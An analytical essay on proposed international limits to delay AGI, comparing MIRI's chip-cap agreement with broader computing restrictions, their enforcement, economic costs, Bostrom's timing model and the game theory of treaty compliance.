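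Limits on chips cannot prevent developers from finding better methods, so the agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A technique for training large models on thousands of scattered home computers might count as both. To find violations, the coalition would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. These measures are much less reliable than counting chips, since a few people can work on an idea without buying anything unusual.

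The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council and could add other members later. Each could gather its own evidence about the other, so neither would have to rely on a neutral inspectorate. Scher and colleagues would also apply the rules to countries that did not sign, because they estimate that an agreement between the two powers alone would last only until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years. The coalition would refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to these countries and could impose sanctions or visa bans. If none of this worked, it would "disrupt" the country's AGI project, which could mean sabotage or force.

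### What sixteen chips could do in secret

MIRI's limit of 15,840 trillion operations per second equals the top speed of 16 H100 chips, at 990 trillion each. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training because they spend time waiting for data. If they average half that speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about four years.

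The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of hardware, always at half speed. The figures for the gaming card are especially rough because its maker measures speed differently.

| Hardware | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 8 years | 760 years | Unmonitored |
| One H100 | 8 months | 64 years | Unmonitored |
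| 8 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | Unmonitored |
| 16 H100s | 15 days | 4 years | Unmonitored |
| 20,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Monitored facility only |

Somebody who secretly bought 16 H100s could train a forbidden model, but would have to run them continuously for about four years. During that time a chip might fail, an employee might talk, or inspectors might find the site. The limit on chips therefore protects the upper threshold fairly well.

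The sixteen-chip limit does little to enforce the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The same owner would pass it in about two weeks, and after a year would have reached 2.5 × 10^23, a quarter of the legal maximum, without approval. Enforcing the approval rule on owners this small depends on honesty and whistleblowers. To make 10^22 FLOP take four years as well, the limit would have to be a hundred times lower, at about a sixth of an H100. One or two gaming cards can do that much, so ordinary gamers would have to register their computers. Sixteen chips looks like a compromise that prevents hidden runs of 10^24 FLOP within any short period and leaves home computers alone, but lets small developers cheat on smaller runs.

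Others with views close to MIRI's would set the limit lower. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* openly advocates controlling how many advanced AI chips individuals can own, and suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. That would double both times, to about a month and eight years. It argues for erring on the low side because a limit that was too low would make projects harder for a few people with $270,000 to spend on nine chips, whereas everyone would die if it were too high. This is persuasive for a choice between eight chips and 16. As a general rule, though, it would justify lowering the limit until it covered laptops, so the argument is incomplete without some account of how much safety each reduction adds.

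Inspectors would need constant access to large data centres. An annual visit would be almost useless, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a little over a day (bottom row of the table).

An offender could also hide ten groups of 16 chips in different buildings and connect them over the internet. If the slow connections didn't delay training, the ten groups would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months. In reality they would cause some delay, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication. Such methods are one reason the draft forbids research that would make verification harder.

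### Other ways to control the chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. The draft treaty also forbids AGI and superintelligence by name, and defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. An AGI trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would therefore still be illegal, at least if somebody recognised it as AGI.

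MIRI's draft forbids new training above the limit, while Miotti's also forbids possessing or using a model above it. A company running DeepSeek-R1 could continue under MIRI's agreement, but under Miotti's the company and anyone else who had downloaded the model would have to delete it. Deleting models of that size would be more disruptive now than when Miotti wrote his draft, because many more people use them.

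Miotti's lower threshold is 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's. A single H100 could do that much computation in 23 days. Developers of systems above this level would have to follow safety regulations, which might include risk assessments, information security and outside audits. His definition of "advanced hardware" covers any chip that can be used to build a system above the same level. Taken literally, this includes a gaming card, which would take about nine months to reach the threshold. But countries would have to report only large concentrations of such chips, so the definition might not affect gamers much.

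Miotti's treaty sets no maximum number of chips. Countries would report their own hardware and promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency and the details of outside inspection. They would also rehearse emergency measures, such as stopping a training run as it crossed the limit or cutting off public access to a dangerous model. They would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and the agency could lift the upper one if it found compelling evidence that it could build AGI safely. The treaty would be easier to sign than MIRI's because it postpones the hardest questions, but until countries settled them, it would give a suspicious government little reason to believe the others.

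In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes using the chips themselves to enforce many of the rules. He wants governments to prohibit a runaway development of superintelligence but only manage existing general-purpose AI. A prohibition needs precise definitions, and it has to be international because a developer can evade a national one by moving abroad. Managing existing systems involves more grey areas, and individual countries can do much of it.

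Aguirre considers hardware the natural thing to control because, unlike software, it can't be copied for free or sent across a border in seconds. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, but notes that chips can have security features built in. Many phones already accept only approved operating systems and become useless if stolen. With similar cryptography, an AI chip could detect its location and shut down if moved. It could also carry a list of the chips it may connect to. If each chip in a group of 16 listed only the other 15, the owner could not connect the group to a larger cluster.

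A regulator could also license a fixed amount of training or use, after which the chip would need new permission. If each licence covered only a small amount of work, the regulator could turn a model off by not renewing the licence. Aguirre also suggests limiting how fast models can run, which would restrict how much a trained AI could do in a given time. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP applies only to training.

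These features would restrict chips directly, so fewer inspectors would be needed. They would not help with chips already sold without them, which a government would still have to find by other means. Whoever controlled the features would also gain considerable power over other people's computers.

### Which computers the agreement leaves alone

Under MIRI's draft, phones, laptops, games consoles and home computers would stay as they are. It would take about 190 RTX 4090 cards, or some 20,000 recent smartphones, to reach the limit of 16 H100s. A university department could keep a small cluster of AI chips without telling anybody. Large data centres could keep operating if inspectors could check what they were used for. A weather service whose supercomputer exceeded the limit could keep forecasting with it under the same condition.

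Steven Byrnes thought that a single RTX 4090 would probably be enough to run AGI once people knew how to build it efficiently. If he is right, MIRI's limits on chips, which exempt home computers, would leave the necessary hardware in a great many homes. The agreement would then deliberately rely on its restrictions on research to keep anyone from learning how to use that hardware for AGI. How long that could work depends on how fast methods improve under the ban.

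### Would chip controls create a surveillance state?

In mid-2026, *AI 2040*, by the research group AI Futures Project, started a dispute about this kind of control. *AI 2040* describes and recommends a scenario, also called Plan A, for how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would allow AI to improve under a slowly rising ceiling, so it is not an outright ban. It would still require both governments to know where all the AI chips are, for the same reason as MIRI's agreement.

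Several critics called this an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the broader worry that the plan would fail to meet its own goals and also destroy things the reviewer cares about.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, replied that the rules would apply to very few owners. Chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers of the chips would need permission to resell them. Data centres would have to defend themselves against cyber-attack, and those that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either the United States or China would be able to halt the chips remotely.

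Alexander compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors find the system annoying, but it has not produced a police state. He thinks AI chips would be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. He guesses that chip-making would go from about average regulation to being among the most regulated 5% of American industries, and that chips would cost a few percent more, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

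The comparison works for the paperwork but not for the remote switch, since no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy. A country that relied on AI to run its hospitals or its army would have to trust two governments never to use that switch as a threat. This concern is more about power between states than about surveillance of individuals, but inspections alone do not resolve it.

Alexander also points out that governments already regulate chips this way without much protest. By his account, the Trump administration imposed rules in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers had to check the identity of their customers and of their customers' customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm that they were no faster than reported. He doubts that the people who objected to Plan A had noticed. The example shows that such rules are feasible,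 although a condition on selling some chips to a rival is milder than a permanent register of all chips.

He accepts that Plan A would substantially restrict freedom. He lists stricter regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and a ban, starting after 2030, on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough compute could build something similar. A government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish, which would concentrate power instead of spreading it. But he doesn't think the ban itself would involve surveillance, because nobody would search people's computers for models they already had.

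Alexander's readers disagreed with him mainly about home computers. He answers that an H100 AI chip costs around $40,000, so a computer that cost less does not contain one. Joining many weaker chips together works badly. He reports that the largest training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could use that many in secret.

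These figures are less reassuring for an agreement with a lower limit. If a leading model takes 10^27 FLOP (an assumed figure), 0.1% of that is 10^24, the point at which MIRI would forbid training. Under that limit, an offender would need only 0.005 to 0.01% of the world's phones and computers. That is still a very large number of devices, but a company with popular software or a criminal who had infected many machines might control enough of them.

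Several readers answered that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other chips. An AI chip is an improved version of something billions of people own, whereas uranium enrichment resembles no consumer product. Both AI and computer graphics consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers. One reader who builds home workstations from second-hand server parts feared losing them, and feared locked chips even more.

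Other readers replied that laws often draw arbitrary lines without requiring a dictatorship. American food inspectors, for example, accept an average of three rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter but not four. The counterargument was that nobody profits from extra hairs in apple butter, whereas a chipmaker could make a lot of money from a chip just below the limit. Regulators would then have to lower the limit to cover that chip, perhaps several times.

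Some evidence suggests that the boundary is real today. One reader looked into renting out an RTX 4070, a cheaper gaming card than the 4090, for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity. But the rental price is low partly because developers can rent much better chips. If the law made those unavailable, gaming cards would be the best hardware left, and developers would have a strong reason to learn to use them.

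The plan also anticipates that the boundary will weaken. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, the plan would limit the total through tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. He describes the permits as a tax and expects the redesign to make them unnecessary. Such a redesign may not be possible. A chip that could not multiply grids of numbers would be useless for games, and one that did so only for games would have to detect what its owner was doing, which is the surveillance the readers objected to. A more modest redesign could make AI training slow and expensive without preventing it.

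Alexander seems right about which owners these rules would affect now, and his readers seem right that the rules would affect more owners if they lasted. One RTX 4090 has about 1/190 of the capacity that MIRI would allow without monitoring. If gaming cards doubled in speed every two years (an invented rate), a single card would reach the limit in about 15 years. Plan A would be over by then, but MIRI's agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary. Its members would have to choose between inspecting home computers, stopping them from getting faster, and raising the limit to a level they had considered too dangerous.

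## What each restriction would cost people alive today

Both kinds of restriction would delay whatever good AGI might do for people. A broad restriction would also take away some of the computing they already use. To enforce either, governments would have to spend money and intrude on some people's freedom. If both delayed AGI equally, the choice between them would depend mostly on the loss of ordinary computing and the burdens of enforcement. The delay would still matter in deciding whether to have any restriction at all.

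### Slower improvement in AI services

The most predictable loss is slower improvement in AI services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what customers would give up if an AI company did more safety research before its most dangerous work. The scenario begins with an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work. At full speed, the company needs another 18 months to build an AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task, and there is a 75% chance that humans lose control along the way.

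Gan then supposes that the company puts all its compute into safety research first and develops the stronger AI later. The company's compute doubles every six months, so if it starts development a year late, it can do the same work with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it devotes the rest to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research works better, the company can start development after only 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4%.

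These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses about how dangerous AI is and how much safety research helps, so they are rough. Customers would also fare differently under MIRI's draft agreement, because they could keep using existing models from the first day but might wait decades for better ones.

### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

A wait of decades would harm people alive today far more if superintelligence could cure the diseases that are going to kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

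Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, he assumes that everyone dies immediately. If the probability of disaster is *x*, launching superintelligence today gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

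People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. During each year of waiting, about one person in 40 dies who might have benefited. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ the rate after it (0.0007), and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of disaster. Bostrom's formula implies that people live longest on average if they launch when the risk has fallen to

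(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 19%. Starting from 20%, people would wait eight months. Starting from 50%, they would wait 9.4 years. If researchers remove half the remaining risk each year, the launch point drops to about 3% because each year of waiting does more good, but people starting from 50% still reach it in under four years. If researchers remove only 1% a year, the launch point is 69%, so people facing a 50% chance of extinction would launch at once because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly.

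Bostrom then adds three complications. People may value later years less than earlier ones, life may be better after superintelligence, and an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table adds these one at a time, with figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| What the model counts | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
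|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| Also discounts future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
| Also makes later life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
| Also gives less weight to extra years in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best wait is usually short unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. In the simplest version, people facing a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year would wait about 31 years (the published table has 14.3, which a reader identified as a typo). Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, could therefore accept Bostrom's method and still want a ban lasting decades. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That argument conflicts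 with Bostrom's method, because his simplest model gives no reason to wait when a 10% risk falls by a tenth each year.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60, the same formula would extend the eight-month wait to almost 11 years. A person who doubts that superintelligence would bring such long lives has much less reason to hurry.

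### When to pause

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. Once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, researchers could study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years.

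A broad restriction and an AGI-only agreement would both put the whole delay before AGI exists, whereas Bostrom's late pause would come after it is built. Scher and colleagues defend the earlier delay because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would need more invasive rules, because they would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones. Bostrom's late pause could save more lives if developers can keep a finished AGI contained and agree to wait, but if they can't, there may be no pause.

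### Who would gain from an earlier launch

People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom concludes that they should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people do. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the wait. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

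All this assumes that everyone gets the treatments. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average gain across all eight billion people would be only about four and a half hours.

### Objections to the model

Many replies to Bostrom point to what he leaves out, especially future generations. One reader reran the simplest model, assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone born later. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and people still expect about 1,000 more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the reader considered. Even modest concern for future generations therefore supports a delay much closer to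 the one MIRI wants.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain killing of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade horrifying. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. His answer is reasonable, but it means life expectancy alone cannot settle the question.

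In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people do not think about their lives this way. He doubts that they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom does have some evidence that people value a longer life more than others assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But those patients were not putting anyone else's life at risk. The demand for consent is harder to dismiss, although it also applies to a long ban, since some people who would rather have taken the risk would die waiting.

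Other readers pointed out that superintelligence is not the only way to extend life. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile. He calculates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now.

The AGI-only agreement would be better for medical research. MIRI's draft agreement makes exceptions for safe AI systems with a single application, so medical researchers could keep their computers and many of their AI tools. A broad restriction on computing could deprive them of both. More people might therefore die during the broad restriction, even if it delayed AGI by the same amount.

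### What ordinary computing is worth

According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the digital economy produced about 10% of American GDP in 2022. This figure includes such things as hardware, software, telecommunications and online shopping. It excludes most of the work of banks and hospitals, which could hardly operate normally without computers, so it understates how much of the economy depends on computing.

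The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2013 how much information technology adds to growth in American output per hour. They counted the extra output from giving workers more and better equipment, and the gains from producing that equipment more efficiently. From 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year, and information technology contributed about 1.5 percentage points. From 2004 to 2012, growth was about 1.6% a year, and information technology contributed about 0.6 points.

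A ban on faster chips would threaten productivity growth but leave existing machines in place. If it cut that growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, output per hour would be about 6% lower after ten years than without the ban, and 11% lower after twenty. The real loss might be smaller, because programmers could still improve software. Taking machines away would be much worse, because people would also lose gains they already have.

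GDP largely misses the value of services that people use without paying. To estimate it, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked large online samples of Americans whether they would give up a service for a year in return for a sum of money, which varied from person to person. In 2017, the median sum people required was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps. Those offers were hypothetical, but the researchers paid some participants to stop using Facebook for a month, and the median sum required in 2016 was about $48.

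The prices for search, email and maps add up to nearly $30,000 a year, not far below a typical American's income at the time. Few people could pay that much to keep the services, so the figures are better evidence of how strongly people would resist losing them than of what they would pay. Which services people would lose depends on the limit. With 1985-level computers, which Cogliati says he would accept, people could still send email, but nobody could run a modern search engine.

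### The chip shortage of 2021

The chip shortage of 2021 shows what can happen when an industry cannot get enough chips. Carmakers cancelled orders when their factories closed early in the pandemic, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies instead. Demand for cars then recovered sooner than the carmakers had expected. The research firm S&P Global Mobility estimated that missing chips kept them from building more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another three million in 2022. They built about 77 million in 2021, so the shortage cut that year's production by roughly a ninth of what it would otherwise have been.

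Many of the missing chips were cheap and used old designs. But a carmaker could not finish a $30,000 car without a part worth a few dollars, so a chip's price is a poor measure of the harm of going without it. American used-car prices rose by more than a third during 2021, partly because new cars were scarce. The increase hurt people who could not afford a new car.

Chipmakers sold more chips in 2021 than in any previous year, but carmakers still ran short because demand had grown even faster and they needed particular types. A broad restriction could reduce the total supply, and many industries would run short at once. Governments could limit the harm by phasing in the restriction and reserving chips for essential uses, which nobody had time to arrange in 2021. But they would have to know which uses were essential, even for the cheapest chips.

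### Countries that depend on cheap processors

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen expects a limit on chip-making to keep the price of processing power from falling below a certain level, which would particularly hurt makers of devices with small built-in processors and buyers in developing countries. He adds that slower economic growth kills people because poverty does. He offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Rich customers pay for each new generation of chips, and poorer customers benefit when older ones become cheap. If the new generations stopped, prices would fall more slowly, and everyone would compete for the same stock.

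In Kenya, for example, people use basic phones to send each other money through a service called M-Pesa. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. A basic phone performs perhaps 10^8 operations per second. A limit a thousand times below Byrnes's gaming card would allow it, but a limit a thousand times below Yudkowsky's 1995 computer would not. Either limit could also forbid the much larger computers that process the payments.

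### What the AI industry and its investors would lose

An AGI-only agreement would affect few chips but a great deal of money. The consultancy Deloitte forecast that AI chips would make up less than 0.2% of the chips sold in 2026 but bring in roughly half of the chip industry's revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, much of it in data centres for AI, and the planned total has since risen.

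Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets. Companies could still use their data centres to run existing models, so investors would not lose the whole $725 billion. They would lose the extra income the equipment would have earned with better models. Shareholders, including ordinary people whose pension funds own shares in these companies, would bear much of this loss. Construction workers would lose work and chipmakers would lose sales. Bostrom warns that a pause could lead to a recession, after which people might fight harder over limited resources.

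MIRI's draft agreement would let owners keep their chips, which avoids a larger loss. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version partly so that people could keep using today's AI. They concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, although its rivals could benefit.

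Other buyers of chips might benefit. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary computer memory, according to the manufacturer Micron. As manufacturers switched to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary memory became scarce and its price rose steeply from late 2025. If AI companies bought less of it, manufacturers could make more memory for phones and laptops. The benefit might not last, because companies would still need memory to run existing models, and manufacturers expecting lower sales would probably cancel new factories.

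### The cost of enforcement

No one has published a budget for enforcing either restriction, but the number of people each would supervise gives some idea of how their costs would differ. Inspectors under MIRI's proposal would mainly watch data centres, chip factories and AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Those people would bear an unusually heavy burden, since they might have to abandon their field and answer inspectors' questions about their work. Companies and governments would also risk revealing secrets to the inspectors.

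Hobbyists and small laboratories would lose some freedom too. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* that their limit on privately owned chips would cause a real loss.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Bostrom worries that the systems used to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would shift AI work to the military, where the public has less oversight. Both dangers are hard to quantify, but a treaty requiring inspections of military as well as civilian data centres would at least reduce the danger from military AI work.

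A broad restriction with a low limit would require far more supervision. Police would have to look for forbidden machines among billions of phones and computers, many of them in private homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and consider it morally undesirable even if it were possible.

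## Why agreement may be the hard part, and what follows

A broad computing restriction would cost people far more than an AGI-only agreement, but the extra cost might be worthwhile if it prevented many more catastrophes. The binding-constraint argument, that it would add little, rests on three premises:

1. Either restriction needs the consent of the same governments.
2. Governments are less likely to consent to a restriction that costs them more.
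3. An AGI-only agreement would be enough to prevent AGI if its members kept it.

If all three hold, people who want to delay AGI should spend their effort on reaching any agreement at all rather than a broader one.

### How much safety the broader ban could add

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% with no agreement, 10% under an AGI-only agreement and 5% under a broad restriction. The AGI-only agreement then removes 20 percentage points of risk, and the broad restriction removes 25. To reduce expected risk by at least as much, the broad restriction needs at least 20/25, or 80%, of the AGI-only agreement's chance of being signed. If the AGI-only agreement had a 10% chance, the broad one would need at least 8%.

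With a 10% chance of an AGI-only agreement, the total risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30%, or 28%. Doubling the chance of agreement would cut the risk by two percentage points, to 26%. Switching to the broad restriction would cut it by only half a point, to 27.5%, even if governments were just as likely to accept it.

The difficulty of reaching agreement is the main limit on reducing risk only while agreement is unlikely. If an AGI-only agreement already had an 80% chance, the total risk would be 14%. Making that agreement certain would reduce the risk to 10%, but so would switching to the broad restriction with the same 80% chance of agreement.

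The example also assumes that the AGI-only agreement works quite well, leaving a 10% risk. If it left a 20% risk, the broad restriction would do as well even if it were only 40% as likely to be agreed. However, the 5% risk left by the broad restriction excludes any catastrophe that the restriction itself might cause.

### Whose consent each restriction needs

Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty and heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that Western countries and like-minded democracies control most of the supply of advanced AI chips. These countries could therefore stop most production of these chips without asking China. That looks like an exception to the claim that both restrictions need the same governments to agree.

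The exception is probably temporary. China makes its own, less advanced chips, and would have a strong reason to improve them if it could buy no others. The United States and its allies would also have to close some of their most profitable factories while China kept its own open. They would be unlikely to keep them closed for long without a Chinese promise in return.

An AGI-only agreement can start with the few countries capable of training a leading model. A low limit on computing power would need the consent of many more governments, because many more countries can make chips with 1990s methods.

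### Whether a higher cost makes consent less likely

Participants in an online discussion about slowing AI compared fossil fuels with genetically modified crops, two technologies that have worried the public. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, so replacing them is slow and expensive, and production has continued despite strong public concern. Genetically modified crops were new, so governments could hold them back without taking away anything people relied on. On this comparison, computers are like fossil fuels, and AGI is closer to the crops when they were new. The comparison is imperfect because investors have already spent enormous sums in the expectation of better AI, but nobody yet relies on AGI for essential work such as running a hospital.

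A broad restriction might win allies that a narrow one would not. Campaigners for privacy or against the power of technology companies dislike much of modern computing, and one participant wanted to work with them. Another replied that such movements ask for remedies that fit their complaints. Privacy campaigners have asked for data protection laws, and in his view they would have failed if they had tried to ban computers. He seems right about any restriction that covers phones and laptops, though people who object to noisy data centres might support limiting them.

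Governments also care about how much their rivals lose. An AGI-only agreement would take away America's lead in AI but leave China its electronics factories, while a ban on most computers would hurt both. An American president might conceivably prefer the ban, despite losing more, because China would lose more too. But only a very hostile president would make that choice, and the same terms would make China less willing to agree.

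### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The argument also assumes that governments would keep an agreement only not to build AGI. Whether they would may depend on whether the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by building AGI whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built it than if both did. Each therefore wants to break its promise even when it is sure the other will not. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. In that case, each power would most prefer that neither build AGI, so each would keep the agreement as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

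The game the powers are in depends mostly on how dangerous their leaders think AGI is. Suppose each country scores the present situation as 0, winning a race to AGI safely as +10, watching the other win as −20, and a catastrophe as −90. Assume also that if both build, each is equally likely to win, and a catastrophe is no more likely than if only one builds. The table shows each country's average score at three levels of believed risk.

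| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Neither builds | It builds alone | Both build | Only the other builds | Trust it needs in the other before it should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +5 | −9.3 | −23.5 | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −15.2 | −28.4 | 87% |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −30.5 | −41 | 34% |

If leaders put the risk at 5%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because building alone (+5) beats mutual restraint (0). Above 10%, they are in a stag hunt, where each country does best to hold back if the other does. At 12%, a country should still build unless it is 87% sure that the other will hold back, but at 30% it needs to be only 34% sure. Leaders who see a higher risk can therefore accept much weaker inspections.

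Whether leaders want to cheat depends on how large they believe the risk of catastrophe is. A president who puts it at 5% will want to cheat even if the true risk is 30%. Leaders may also think losing the race is worse than the −20 assumed here. Some people argue publicly that a permanent Chinese dictatorship is a greater danger than AI turning against humanity. If losing were worth −60, a country that put the risk of catastrophe at 30% would need to be 55% sure that its rival would keep the agreement, rather than 34%.

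In the same model, a burdensome restriction is harder to keep. Suppose a broad ban lowers each country's payoff by 8, and a country avoids this loss by breaking the ban. Mutual restraint is now worth −8. If leaders put the risk at 12%, building alone is worth −2, so both countries want to cheat again. They are back in a stag hunt only if their leaders put the risk above 18%. Some leaders would therefore be frightened enough to keep an AGI-only agreement but not a broad one.

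### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a treaty, so they must want to stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such agreements can attract many countries only when cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve by acting alone.

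A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each country that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If four countries sign, each gains 4 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one of them quits, the other three would each have a net loss of 0.5 by continuing, so they quit too, and nobody gains anything. All four therefore stay. A fifth country gets 4 by staying out but only a net 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With a hundred countries, universal restraint would give each a net gain of 96.5, yet only four would sign.

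The two AI superpowers are more like the example's four members than its fifth country. If either left, the other would probably leave too, so each has to compare the agreement with an unrestrained race. Smaller countries would be tempted to stay out and benefit from others' restraint. In the example, a penalty of more than 2.5 for staying out would make joining worthwhile. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would penalize countries that stay out by refusing to sell them chips.

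Barrett later argued, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that a treaty can sometimes achieve more by demanding less. Economists call a treaty's strictness its depth. Ten countries that each cut their pollution by a third reduce the total more than two similar countries that stop polluting entirely. A negotiator may therefore do better with a shallow treaty that many countries sign.

One country that builds AGI could endanger everybody, so restraint by individual countries does not add up in this way. A treaty has to include every country able to build AGI and be strict enough to stop them. Stricter terms than that would drive away signatories without preventing much. This supports the AGI-only agreement, provided that somebody can say how strict it needs to be. Nobody can say with confidence, because researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a supercomputer or only a gaming PC.

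### Inspections that reveal too much

Even leaders who want to keep an agreement need a way to check that the other side is keeping it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the difficulty of checking is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but the more they see, the more they may help an enemy plan an attack. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

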